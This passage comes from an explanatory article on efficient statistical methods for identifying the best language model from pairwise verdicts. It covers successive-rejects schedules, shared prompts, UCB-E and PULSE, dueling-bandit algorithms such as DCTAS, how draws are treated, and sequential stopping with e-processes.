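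The proof allows any scores between 0 and 1, so it covers wins, draws and losses scored as 1, 1/2 and 0. It uses only the range of the scores and ignores the fact that draws reduce their variance. (At a win rate of 0.60, the variance is 0.24 without draws and 0.19 with draws on 20% of prompts.)

Audibert and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any procedure can do with win-or-loss outcomes. Even if a procedure is given all 20 win rates, but not which model has which, its probability of error is at least of order exp(−cn/H₂) for at least one assignment of rates to models. Here c is a constant if no win rate is too close to 0 or 1. Successive Rejects is given none of the win rates, but the budget it needs is within a factor of order log K of the minimum this limit implies.

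### Shorter early rounds

The original schedule is based on comparing the best model with a single weaker one. But the best model drops out only if every remaining rival does at least as well, which is much less likely with 19 rivals than with one. Khair and Komiyama (2026), in *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*, use this fact to shorten the early rounds. In their version, H₁-SR, the number of comparisons is proportional to 2s/(s − 1)² instead of 1/s. For 20 models and 2,000 comparisons, the two schedules give each remaining model these totals.

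| Models in the round | Successive Rejects | H₁-SR |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 64 | 35 |
| 5 | 128 | 87 |
| 3 | 214 | 208 |
| 2 | 320 | 555 |

In the example with A, B and 18 models like C, the longer final raises the chance of picking A from 92% to 97%.

Khair and Komiyama also calculate how fast the probability of error falls as the budget grows, in the worst case for a given difficulty. By their formulas, with 20 models, Successive Rejects achieves a little over half the best possible rate and H₁-SR achieves 93% or more. As the number of models grows, Successive Rejects drops toward a quarter of the best rate, while H₁-SR approaches the best rate. These results assume very large budgets and normally distributed scores. H₁-SR also has an error bound for ordinary budgets that covers scores between 0 and 1, but it is not known whether its schedule is close to optimal for such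 scores.

In simulations of 12 problems with 31 to 80 arms, H₁-SR made fewer errors than the original on ten, and the difference was statistically clear on nine. On a problem based on film ratings, its error rate was 18.3%, compared with 24.9% for the original. But on one artificial problem, its error rate was 15.9%, compared with 5.0%. On that problem, H₁-SR sampled each arm only 27 times before the first elimination, and the original 53 times. All the scores were normally distributed, so the simulations included no wins, draws or losses.

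Both schedules need 19 rounds for 20 models, and the judges must finish each round before the next can start. This works well with an automated judge but could be slow with human experts. A related method, Sequential Halving, drops about half the remaining models after each round and would need about five rounds.

None of these methods can bring back a good model that dropped out through bad luck. Zouhar and colleagues never drop a model, so a good one that starts badly can recover. After a short warm-up, they pick the next model to judge with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank. If the ranking of 20 models stayed the same throughout 2,000 comparisons, the top model would get about 556 and the last about 28.

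Zouhar and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for a ranking target that gives more weight to the top places. Their proof assumes that all models' scores have the same variance, which the researchers say is untrue in practice. They tested their methods on human evaluations of translations, scored from 0 to 1, and found that adaptive allocation ranked the top systems better than an equal split.

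### Comparing models on the same prompts

The calculations above assume that each model gets its own random prompts. The team can separate the models with fewer verdicts if it gives them all the same prompts, because a run of easy or hard prompts then affects every model. If X_A and X_B are the scores of A and B on one prompt, then

Var(X_A − X_B) = σ²_A + σ²_B − 2 Cov(X_A, X_B)

When two candidates play the baseline on the same prompts, the covariance between their scores is usually positive, because both are likely to win on a prompt where the baseline makes a mistake. The variance of the difference between their scores is then lower by twice the covariance than it would be with separate prompts, where the covariance is zero.

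The variances of A and B are 0.1900 and 0.1975, which add up to 0.3875. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × √(0.1900 × 0.1975), or about 0.097, and the variance of the difference is about 0.194. For a 95% chance of picking A, the team needs

n = 1.645² × 0.194 / 0.05² ≈ 210

prompts for each model, instead of about 420. With a correlation of 0.8, it would need only about 84. If the two models were good at opposite kinds of prompts, the correlation would be negative and sharing prompts would make the comparison less precise.

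The team can subtract B's score from A's on each shared prompt, which gives −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 or 1, and calculate the variance of these differences without knowing the correlation in advance.

Shared prompts and early elimination work well together. The next table gives the approximate chance, under the normal approximation, of picking A from the 20 candidates with 2,000 comparisons.

| Schedule | Comparisons for each of the last two | Separate prompts | Shared prompts, correlation 0.5 |
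|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 100 | 79% | 87% |
| Successive Rejects | 320 | 92% | 98% |
| H₁-SR | 555 | 97% | 99.6% |

Testing models on the same questions cannot remove all the noise from a comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions, from "prediction noise", which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Two models that answer the same questions share much of the data noise, but each still has its own prediction noise.

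*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* describes how to share some of the prediction noise too, by having the models use the same source of randomness when they generate answers. On benchmark datasets, this led to the same conclusions with fewer samples. But with pairwise comparisons, it could change the ranking of the models, so a team using wins, draws and losses can't assume that shared randomness only makes its results more precise.

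### Synchronized Successive Rejects

Successive Rejects makes it easy to give models the same prompts because all the remaining models have always had the same number of comparisons. The team can put the prompts in random order and give every remaining model the next ones on the list. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this idea Synchronized Successive Rejects, or SySRs. The paper describes the method as using "paired comparisons", meaning that the models answer the same questions, not that they compete head to head.

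SySRs has no settings to tune, and its performance guarantee improves as the models become more similar. The variance formula shows why. Suppose two models answer 81% and 79% of questions correctly. Picking the better one with 95% probability takes about 2,160 questions if their mistakes are unrelated, but about 670 if they disagree on only 10% of questions.

On 15 standard benchmarks, SySRs had a lower average error rate than every method Lyu and colleagues compared it with, and the smallest worst-case budget for reliably finding the best model. A third-party listing of their results gives an average identification accuracy of 83.5% with 8% of the full budget. According to the lay summary of *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*, the method can reduce the cost of finding the best model by a factor of three.

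The lay summary describes the task as checking whether each answer is correct, so these figures are not evidence about verdicts that include draws. Sharing prompts works the same way for scores of 1, 1/2 and 0, but the saving depends on how strongly the candidates' verdicts are correlated. Two models can both answer correctly but get different verdicts against a baseline because one answer is clearer.

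### UCB-E

The other algorithm that Audibert and colleagues proposed, UCB-E, reconsiders its choice after every comparison instead of following a schedule. If model i has an observed average of μ̂ᵢ after nᵢ comparisons, UCB-E calculates

Bᵢ = μ̂ᵢ + √(a/nᵢ)

and next samples the model with the highest Bᵢ. The square root is a bonus for models with few comparisons, and the parameter a controls its size. With a = 1, a model averaging 0.50 after 25 comparisons has the same priority as one averaging 0.60 after 100, because both have a Bᵢ of 0.70.

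The parameter a is hard to choose. If it is too small, UCB-E may abandon a good model after an unlucky start. If it is very large, UCB-E splits the evaluations equally among the models. The recommended value from the proof is (25/36) × (n − K)/H₁, where H₁ is the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over the models, but calculating it requires the gaps Δᵢ, and a team that knew those would already know which model was best. Audibert and colleagues doubted that estimating H₁ during the evaluation would preserve the guarantee in general. Successive Rejects avoids this problem because its schedule doesn't depend on the gaps.

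Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2025) applied UCB-E to language models in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*. Their version picks a model by the rule above, then draws a random prompt not yet used to test that model. Models are therefore tested on different prompts, which loses much of the benefit of comparing them on the same ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested UCB-E and a variant of it on six sets of data. In four of them, a program marked each answer right or wrong. The other two use AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers against those of a common baseline. (H₁ in this table leaves out the best candidate's own term.)

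| Candidates | Number of candidates × questions | Kind of score | H₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on AlpacaEval | 154 × 805 | Verdict against a baseline | 966 |
| The same without GPT-4 Turbo | 153 × 805 | Verdict against a baseline | 4,462 |
| Models and settings on PIQA | 103 × 1,000 | Right or wrong | 10,273 |
| Models and settings on GSM8K | 122 × 1,000 | Right or wrong | 20,562 |
| Prompt wordings on PIQA | 177 × 1,546 | Right or wrong | 66,284 |
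| Prompt wordings on GSM8K | 205 × 784 | Right or wrong | 107,445 |

The two algorithms could find the best candidate with 5% to 15% of the usual resources. Zhou and colleagues report that a full AlpacaEval run on 153 models costs almost $800. They removed GPT-4 Turbo from one version of the dataset because it was both the judge and the clear winner. This raised H₁, a measure of how hard the best model is to identify, more than fourfold.

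Even so, the evidence from pairwise verdicts comes from the two easiest problems in the table. On AlpacaEval with all 154 models, H₁ is less than 1% of the roughly 124,000 possible evaluations. For the prompt wordings on GSM8K, it is about two thirds of the 161,000 possible evaluations, so a much smaller share could be skipped.

### Predicting the missing scores

The variant, UCB-E-LRF, also predicts scores it hasn't measured. It starts from a mostly empty table with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. If models tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts, a few numbers for each model and each prompt may be enough to reproduce most of the table. Mathematicians call such a table "low-rank", and LRF stands for low-rank factorization. In the extreme case, where a table of 20 models and 1,000 prompts has a rank of exactly one, 1,019 well-placed scores would determine all 20,000.

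UCB-E-LRF first collects some scores at random. It then fits the low-rank model several times, each time leaving out some of the observed scores, and uses the disagreement among the fits to measure uncertainty. It picks the language model whose average score plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest, and tests it on the prompt where its predicted score is most uncertain. Finally, it recommends the language model with the highest average over observed and predicted scores.

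Zhou and colleagues found that plain UCB-E worked best when the leading candidates were far apart, and UCB-E-LRF when they were close. But UCB-E-LRF's final recommendation relies on scores predicted by a low-rank model, so a candidate with unusual strengths can lose if the model underrates it.

Tolochinsky and colleagues designed PULSE to correct this bias. It uses UCB-E's rule to pick a model, draws an untested question at random, and checks the prediction against the actual score. Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions. A model has answered 100 of them and got 60 right, and its predicted scores on the other 900 add up to 540. The next question has a predicted score of 0.8, and the model answers it correctly. The prediction was 0.2 too low, so PULSE adds 0.2 for each of the 900 untested questions:

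(60 + 540 + 0.2 × 900) / 1,000 = 0.78

If the model had answered incorrectly, the correction would have been −0.8 × 900 and the estimate −0.12. Accuracy can't be negative, but the average of these estimates over all 900 possible next questions is exactly the model's true accuracy, however bad the predictions are. PULSE averages the estimates from all the steps at which it picked that model.

Good predictions make the corrections smaller and the estimates less noisy. PULSE multiplies the predictions by a weight between 0 and 1, which it sets from earlier results and which should be near zero when the predictions are uninformative. With the best weight, the variance of each estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be without predictions, where ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual scores. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 25%, and one of 0.8 reduces it by 64%. The average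 of these estimates keeps some noise from the early ones even after a model has answered every question, when the plain average of its scores would be exact.

Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on right-or-wrong scores from about 4,400 models and 21,500 questions. They used the older half of the models to learn about the questions and searched for the best model among the newer half. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to identify the best model in 95% of runs. A version that treated predictions as real scores did worst throughout, even compared with UCB-E without predictions.

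That result seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' success with uncorrected predictions, but the two studies used different data and prediction models. The uncorrected version in the PULSE experiments also drew its questions at random, whereas UCB-E-LRF picks the most uncertain ones. Tolochinsky and colleagues did not test UCB-E-LRF, so it is still unclear which of the two methods is better.

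PULSE also had a budget of 540,800 calls and could learn about the questions from thousands of older models, advantages that the team with 20 candidates lacks. It began by testing every model on 64 questions. Doing the same for 20 models would take 1,280 judgments, more than the team's original budget of 1,000. The team would need a shorter warm-up and, ideally, old verdicts on the same prompts against the same baseline.

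PULSE's analysis covers only right-or-wrong scores, but Tolochinsky and colleagues expect that extending it to other scores will take only minor changes. The correction already works for draws. If the model in the example had drawn on a prompt with a predicted score of 0.8, the correction would be −0.3 × 900 and the estimate 0.33, and the average over all possible next prompts would still equal the true win rate. The prediction model would have to estimate an expected score instead of the probability of a correct answer.

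## Choosing which pairs of models to compare

Playing every candidate against a common baseline compares any two of them only indirectly. In the earlier example, picking A over B with 95% probability took about 840 verdicts against the baseline, or about 420 with shared prompts. Suppose A and B play each other instead, and A's win rate is 0.55, roughly what the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from their win rates of 0.60 and 0.55 against the baseline. With the same share of draws, the team then needs only about 214 verdicts, because each one compares the two models directly. But 20 candidates form 190 pairs, so the team has to decide which pairs are worth comparing.

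### The dueling-bandit setting

In a *dueling bandit* problem, model i beats model j with an unknown probability pᵢⱼ. At each step, the procedure uses the results so far to pick a pair of models, then records which one wins. The usual goal is to find the Condorcet winner. Almost none of this theory allows draws.

*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes the original version, which Yue and co-authors proposed in 2009. They assumed that the arms have a true order. They also assumed that if i ranks above j and j above k, then i's lead over k is at least the larger of i's lead over j and j's lead over k, and at most their sum.

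Language models do not seem to fit this assumption. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) checked seven sets of preference data covering text, images, video and search. None satisfied the condition on the size of the leads, and only three were consistent with any single order, but all seven had a Condorcet winner. Some of the violations could be noise. In one set of image generators, B beat D 52% of the time, D beat C 52% and C beat B 51%, which is a cycle only if those small leads are real. For three of the sets, the researchers kept any group of models in which every pair had met at least once, so some of the win rates may come from very few votes.

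### Ruling out a model through any opponent

A Condorcet winner wins more often than it loses against every other model. The team can therefore rule out a model by showing that one opponent beats it, even if that opponent is not the best model. Once the team has ruled out 19 of its 20 candidates, the last one must be the winner, if a Condorcet winner exists.

This can save a great deal of work. In the earlier example, P beat both Q and R only 51% of the time, while Q beat R 90% of the time. Ruling out R through P takes on the order of 10,000 duels, but ruling it out through Q takes only a handful. (Q is harder, because only P beats it.)

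### The lowest possible cost

Gharat and colleagues calculate how cheaply any procedure could find the Condorcet winner when some models cost more to run than others. A duel between m and n costs cₘ + cₙ, the price of one answer from each. The procedure must keep its probability of error below δ whatever the table of win probabilities, as long as there is a Condorcet winner. Its average total cost is then at least

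ln(1/(4δ)) × Σₘ minₙ [(cₘ + cₙ) / d(pₘₙ, 1/2)]

The sum covers every model m except the winner, and the minimum covers every opponent n that beats m. The function d measures how much evidence one duel provides, on average, that m's chance of winning is below one half:

d(p, 1/2) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

The quantity d is zero when p is 1/2 and grows roughly with the square of the distance from 1/2. Dividing the price of a duel by d gives the price of a unit of evidence, and the minimum is that price for the cheapest opponent. The logarithm in front is the amount of evidence needed, about 3.2 units for an error of 1%. Each losing model has its own term because a duel provides evidence only against the model that tends to lose it.

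Suppose δ is 0.01 and every duel costs 2. If m beats an opponent 40% of the time, d is about 0.0201, and ruling out m through that opponent costs

3.219 × 2 / 0.0201 ≈ 320

or 160 duels. If m beats another opponent only 30% of the time, d is about 0.0823 and the cost falls to about 78, or 39 duels. The second opponent is the better choice unless a duel with it costs more than about four times as much.

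The formula also shows how to divide the money. Each losing model's share of the total cost is its own term divided by the sum of all the terms. That whole share goes to duels with the model's cheapest opponent, or is split in any way among opponents that are equally cheap. With 20 models, the ideal plan therefore needs only 19 of the 190 pairs.

These prices don't include the cost of judging. A fee for each verdict adds the same amount to every pair, so differences between the models' prices matter less. When an expert spends an hour on each comparison, the team should mostly ignore the cost of the answers and choose the opponent that beats the weak model most clearly.

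### Tracking the ideal plan

The ideal plan depends on win probabilities that the team does not know. Gharat and colleagues' algorithm, DCTAS (Dueling Bandit Cost-Aware Track and Stop), estimates them as it goes. It compares every pair once and then repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate the ideal share of duels for each pair, treating the observed win rates as the true ones.
2. If any pair has had fewer than √t duels after t steps, choose the pair with the fewest.
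3. Otherwise, add up each pair's ideal shares from all the steps so far and choose the pair that is furthest behind its total.

The second step prevents an unlucky start from permanently excluding a useful pair, but it requires many duels when there are many models. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so an even split gives each pair t/190 duels, which stays below √t until t reaches 36,100. DCTAS would therefore split roughly its first 36,000 duels evenly. With five models, this phase ends after about 100 duels.

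To decide when to stop, DCTAS adds up the evidence against each model. If m has had Nₘₖ duels with k and won a share p̂ₘₖ of them, the evidence that m is not the winner is

Eₘ = Σₖ Nₘₖ d(p̂ₘₖ, 1/2)

where the sum includes only opponents that have beaten m more often than not. The stopping statistic for models i and j is Zᵢⱼ = Eⱼ − Eᵢ. DCTAS stops and returns i when Zᵢⱼ is above a threshold for every other model j. In other words, there must be much more evidence against each rival than against i.

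As δ approaches zero, the number of duels DCTAS needs, divided by ln(1/δ), falls to the lowest possible value. At ordinary error levels this ratio can be much higher, because the threshold must also allow for checking the results after every duel. With three models and an error level of 1%, the threshold after 3,000 duels is about 36 units of evidence, compared with 3.2 in the lower bound.

The guarantee also requires a Condorcet winner. If the models form a cycle, there is evidence against each of them, but the differences can still pass the threshold, so DCTAS could return a model that loses to one of its rivals.

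### Tests with different prices

The first test used three artificial models. Model 1 beat model 2 with probability 0.63 and model 3 with probability 0.65, and model 2 beat model 3 with probability 0.60. Answers from models 2 and 3 cost 1 each, while the price of an answer from model 1 varied from 1 to 19. Gharat and colleagues ran 500 trials at each price, with an error setting of 0.01.

When model 1 cost 4, the ideal plan changed as follows.

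| Pair | Share of duels, ignoring prices | Share of duels, using prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 57% | 37% |
| 1 and 3 | 43% | 0% |
| 2 and 3 | 0% | 63% |

Model 1 is the stronger opponent for model 3, but ruling out model 3 now costs less with model 2. The lower-bound formula gives about 254 duels against model 2 and 165 against model 1, yet the duels against model 2 cost 4% less in total. If model 1's price were 19, they would cost about a third less. In the trials, DCTAS and the version that ignores prices cost almost the same when model 1 was cheap, but DCTAS became the cheaper of the two as model 1's price rose.

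The second test used win rates from Arena votes and the models' actual prices, with 100 trials for each of four tasks. The error setting was 10⁻¹⁰, far stricter than any team choosing a model would need. The table gives the average cost.

| Task | DCTAS | Same method, ignoring prices | DCTAS with a different stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating images | 2,823 | 2,931 | 1,461 |
| Text | 21.5 | 22.8 | 12.8 |
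| Understanding images | 77.0 | 78.9 | 42.6 |
| Search | 1,015 | 1,079 | 973 |

Taking prices into account saved only 2.4% to 5.9%, and the savings on the two image tasks are small enough to be due to chance. Tracking the ideal plan saved far more. Spending the same amount on every pair cost at least three times as much as DCTAS on every task.

The stopping rule mattered more than the prices too. The alternative in the last column stops when one model has a statistically clear lead over every rival, and it cut the cost by 40% or more on three of the four tasks. It requires the winner to beat each rival directly, however, so it gives up some of the benefit of ruling out a model through a third one. (On image generation, its average cost was also very uncertain, at 1,461 plus or minus 907.)

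All of these trials drew wins and losses at random from fixed tables, so they do not test how DCTAS performs on real prompts. Gharat and colleagues also do not explain how they handled draws when they turned Arena's votes into win rates.

### Finding a strong opponent

The lower bound counts the comparisons needed to confirm that an opponent beats a weak model, but not those needed to find that opponent. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) shows that finding the opponent can take more comparisons than confirming the win when there are many models and the allowed error is not tiny.

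Suppose s of the K models have a lead of at least Δ over a weak model, meaning that each beats it with probability at least 1/2 + Δ. Finding one of them requires trying about K/s opponents, with on the order of 1/Δ² duels each. Confirming the result then takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/Δ² more duels. For example, suppose that among 20 models, one beats the weak model 80% of the time and ten beat it at least 70% of the time. The totals below leave out constants and an extra term for the hardest model to rule out.

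| Error allowed | Find and use the strongest opponent | Use any of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 222 + 51 = 273 | 50 + 115 = 165 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 222 + 256 = 478 | 50 + 576 = 626 |

At an error of 1%, the team should settle for a fairly strong opponent that is easy to find. Searching for the strongest one is worthwhile only at the extreme error level that Gharat and colleagues used in their tests on Arena data.

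Saad and colleagues' algorithm makes this trade-off without knowing the leads in advance. In each round, it searches all the models for a strong opponent for each remaining candidate and estimates how badly the candidate loses to it. It combines this estimate with a measure of how the candidate does against its harder remaining rivals, then drops the lowest-scoring eighth of the candidates. In simulations with 64 artificial models, it needed fewer duels than a method whose guarantee depends only on the winner's own leads. An older method, which finds a strong opponent for each model and then verifies the result, was competitive at that size, but the number of duels it needed grew much faster between 100 and 900 models. All the simulated duels ended in a win or a loss.

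### Sampling the most uncertain pairs

Roy and colleagues, who look for the best model for each kind of prompt, choose pairs by a different principle. When a prompt arrives, the procedure estimates the probability m that one model would beat another on prompts of that kind. It then draws a pair at random, with a probability proportional to the variance of the outcome,

m(1 − m)

The variance is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a pair in which one model wins 90% of the time, so the even pair is about 2.8 times as likely to be chosen. Arena's 2024 rule also used the variance, but it reduced a pair's priority as votes accumulated. Roy and colleagues' rule ignores how many comparisons a pair has already had, which they list as a limitation.

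After T comparisons, the procedure estimates a Bradley-Terry strength for each model on each kind of prompt and recommends the strongest. If real preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the target is the closest fit, using pair weights that the researchers set in advance. Fixing the weights addresses the earlier problem that an adaptive procedure's choice of pairs can change which model comes out strongest.

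Roy and colleagues measure regret as the average difference in strength between the best model for a prompt and the recommended one. They prove that their method's regret after T comparisons shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case, but an even split of comparisons should also achieve it, so any advantage of their method has to come from a smaller constant factor.

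In simulations of 1,000 comparisons, run 100 times for each setting, the rule often had much lower regret than an even split. Roy and colleagues then tested it on three sets of real verdicts. They measured how often the order of the estimated strengths matched the judge's ordering of the two models in a held-out comparison.

| Data | Comparisons used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, 6 models | 100 | Nearly 80% agreement, while an even split was barely better than guessing |
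| Chatbot Arena, about 33,000 votes | 100 | Substantially better than an even split |
| LMArena-140K, 5 recent models | 300 | No better than an even split, and both close to guessing |

The gain on MT-Bench is surprisingly large for a rule that departs so little from an even split. The six models and eight question categories also form 120 combinations of model pair and category, which is more than the number of comparisons. Roy and colleagues suggest that the five recent models are too closely matched, and the categories too broad, for prompt type to predict the winner. The rule becomes an even split when the models in every pair are closely matched.

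Agreement on held-out verdicts also doesn't show that a method has found the best model, because it can gain agreement by ordering two weak models correctly even if it gets the top model wrong.

### Close pairs of weak models

The variance rule gives the most comparisons to pairs that are hard to separate, including pairs of weak models. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, both beat each of the other 18 candidates 80% of the time, and those 18 are evenly matched. If every comparison costs the same, the rule divides them as follows.

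| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Even split | Variance rule | Lower-bound plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 68.1% |
| A or B and a weak model | 36 | 18.9% | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Two weak models | 153 | 80.5% | 86.4% | 0% |

The variance rule assigns even more comparisons to pairs of weak models than an equal split does. Out of 1,000 comparisons, only about six would be between A and B, the one pair that decides which model is best. The plan from the lower bound needs about 940 total comparisons for an error of 1%, none of them between two weak models.

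When the goal is only to find the best model, there is therefore little reason to compare weak models that are close in strength. Ruling out a model by comparing it with one that beats it 52% of the time would take about 4,000 duels, and nearly any stronger opponent would need fewer. If two weak models are equally strong, no number of duels can show which is better. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) points out that the smallest gap in the table is then zero, while all of the winner's own gaps remain positive. A procedure that tries to decide the better model in every pair would never finish, even though finding the winner could be easy.

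Comparing two weak models can still be the best way to rule out the weaker one if the other usually beats it, as with Q and R. Saad and colleagues find that such comparisons help most when the overall winner has only small leads over the other models. In Roy and colleagues' method, comparisons between weak models also improve the estimates of both models' strengths. But Roy and colleagues suggest that dropping models that are clearly inferior for a given kind of prompt would make their method more efficient.

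### What draws do to duel-based methods

DCTAS and the variance rule both assume that every duel has a winner. If the judge sometimes declares a draw, a team can count it as half a win for each model, discard it, or use a formula with three outcomes. In the long run, all three approaches put ahead the model in a pair that wins more often than it loses. Choosing between half credit and discarding draws therefore cannot change which model is the Condorcet winner.

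It can change how long the search takes. Let r be the probability of a draw, and q the model's share of wins among decisive verdicts. With three outcomes, the evidence against a model is the difference between its actual results and the most similar results that a level pair could produce. That level pair has the same draw rate and splits the remaining verdicts evenly, so the draws cancel out. The evidence per comparison is

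(1 − r) × d(q, 1/2)

This is the evidence that remains after discarding the draws. The team loses the money it spent on the drawn comparisons, but using the three-outcome formula would not have recovered it.

Suppose a model wins 28% of its duels with an opponent, draws 30% and loses 42%. It wins 40% of the decisive duels, and its win rate is 0.43 if a draw counts as half a win. For an error of 1%, the lower bound gives the following numbers.

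| Treatment of draws | Evidence per comparison | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half credit in the win-or-loss formula | 0.0098 | 327 |
| Discarded | 0.0141 | 228 |
| Three-outcome formula | 0.0141 | 228 |

Half credit does worse here because the win-or-loss formula gives the variance for an average of 0.43 with no draws, and draws make the results vary less. With the correct variance, half credit would do about as well as the other two.

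Discarding draws causes trouble when the team chooses which pairs to compare. If a model wins 30% of its decisive duels with one opponent, but 80% of their duels are draws, ruling it out through that opponent costs about 391 rather than 78. Using an opponent that it beats 40% of the time without any draws would be better, at 320. To use DCTAS, the team should therefore divide the price of each duel by the share of that pair's duels that are decisive. Discarding draws can also change a model's average win rate or fitted strength, as with X and Y, so it is less safe in Roy and colleagues' method than in a search for the Condorcet winner.

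Giving draws half credit also makes the variance rule overestimate the variance of pairs that often draw. If two versions of the same model draw 90% of the time and split the remaining comparisons evenly, the estimated m is 0.5 and the rule gives the pair its highest priority. But the variance of the score is 0.025, a tenth of the 0.25 the rule uses.

*Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier, 2023) treats a draw as a separate outcome. For each pair of models, the algorithm finds the most likely of the three outcomes. A model gets one point for each pair where that outcome is a win for it and half a point for each pair where it is a draw. The model with the most points is the best. To find a pair's most likely outcome, the algorithm compares only the two most frequent outcomes so far. When draws are the rarest outcome, this amounts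 to discarding them, and the test is close to the best possible for very small error probabilities.

This definition of "best" can differ from the earlier ones. If a model wins 40% of its duels with a rival, draws 45% and loses 15%, both models get half a point, even though the first wins more than twice as often as it loses. Bengs and colleagues also ran their experiments without draws, because they had no other identification algorithm for three outcomes to compare theirs with. In 100 simulated problems with 20 arms and an error setting of 0.01, their algorithm needed about 4,200 duels on average, compared with 29,200 for an older method.

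A team that discards draws should still count them. If two finalists draw 90% of the time, finding the better one may take thousands of comparisons, but its win rate against the other, counting a draw as half a win, is at most 0.55. A team willing to accept a model whose win rate is within 0.05 of 0.5 could stop and take either one.

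## Deciding when to stop and building a full ranking

A team that wants to stop as soon as the evidence is good enough has to keep checking the results, which can cause errors. Unlike an ordinary significance test, the duel-based algorithm DCTAS accounts for repeated checks by setting a high threshold for stopping.

### Why repeated checks cause errors

Suppose A and B are equally good, and the team tests the difference between them at the 5% level. If it tests once, after a preset number of comparisons, it has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a winner. If it tests at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 14%, and with ten tests it is about 19%. The chance rises because each test is another opportunity to mistake a lucky streak for a real difference. If the team kept testing indefinitely, it would eventually declare a winner.

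In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured this effect in rankings. They simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times as the answers came in, with a nominal error rate of 5%. One standard method produced at least one false claim in 30% of runs, and another did so in 51%. With a single planned check, each did so in fewer than 4% of runs.

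One remedy is to plan the checks. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) recommend group sequential testing, which medical researchers use to decide whether to end a trial early. Their version uses the same stricter significance level at every check. With five checks, that level is about 1.6%, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. The team must set the number of checks in advance, so it can't add more if the result is still unclear.

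### Evidence as a bet

An e-process lets the team check after every verdict, with no schedule. It works like the wealth of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis, here that A's win rate against B is at most 1/2. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on A before each verdict. A win for A multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the hypothesis is true, the expected wealth cannot grow, because the average multiplier is 1 when the models are equal and less than 1 when A is worse.

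This limits how often the gambler can get rich by luck. Suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20 units and, if the hypothesis is true, has a probability p of getting there. The expected final wealth is then at least 20p but can't exceed 1, so p is at most 1/20. This limit holds however often the team checks the wealth, so for any allowed error α, the team can reject the hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α.

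Now suppose A wins 60% of decisive comparisons, meaning those that don't end in a draw. The logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201

per decisive comparison. Reaching 20 takes about ln 20 / 0.0201, or 149 of them. Individual runs vary a great deal. Roughly half would finish within 120 decisive comparisons, but one in ten would need 300 or more.

If y is A's score on a comparison, the multiplier is

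1 + λ(y − 1/2)

with λ = 0.4 in this example. With half credit, a draw has y = 1/2 and multiplies the wealth by 1, so it changes nothing. If 30% of comparisons are draws, the team needs about 149/0.7, or 213 comparisons in all. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error guarantee still holds when draws score 1/2, although their experiments contain only wins and losses.

The size of the bet affects how quickly the wealth grows, but not the guarantee. If A wins only 55% of decisive comparisons, multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 make the wealth shrink slightly over time, even though A is better. With 1.1 and 0.9, it grows and reaches 20 after about 600 decisive comparisons. The best bet size depends on A's true win rate, which the team doesn't know. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore set each bet from the earlier verdicts, while Khosravi and Huo average the wealth of five gamblers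 who bet different fractions.

Draws complicate the first approach a little. If A wins 42% of comparisons, draws 30% and loses 28%, its win rate is 0.57, counting each draw as half a win. A bet based on that rate uses multipliers of 1.14 and 0.86 and needs about 234 comparisons. If the team instead bases the bet on A's share of decisive verdicts, which is 60%, it needs about 213.

### Choosing prompts for a pair

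For each pair of models, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues run two e-processes, each representing a bet on one of the models. They stop when either e-process reaches 1/α and return the corresponding model. If one model is better, only the bet on the other can produce an error, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most α. If the models are equal, either bet can produce an error, so the threshold has to be 2/α to keep the total error probability at most α.

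The method also chooses prompts, drawing each one at random with probability q(x), which can differ from the prompt's share p(x) in the target mix. It then multiplies both wealths by p(x)/q(x) as well as by the usual factor. This correction preserves the guarantee even if the method chooses prompts badly.

Prompts on which A is likely to win are the best for proving that A is better, and likewise for B. The method combines the two kinds of prompt, giving more weight to those that favor the model whose bet is ahead. In the earlier example, two prompts are equally common, and one model wins with probability 0.9 on the first and 0.6 on the second. The ideal rule for proving that model better draws the first prompt 58% of the time and reduces the number of verdicts needed from about 23 to 21. The gain can be larger when prompts differ more. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, even a perfect predictor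 could at most nearly double the growth rate, and only if each prompt always favored the same model.

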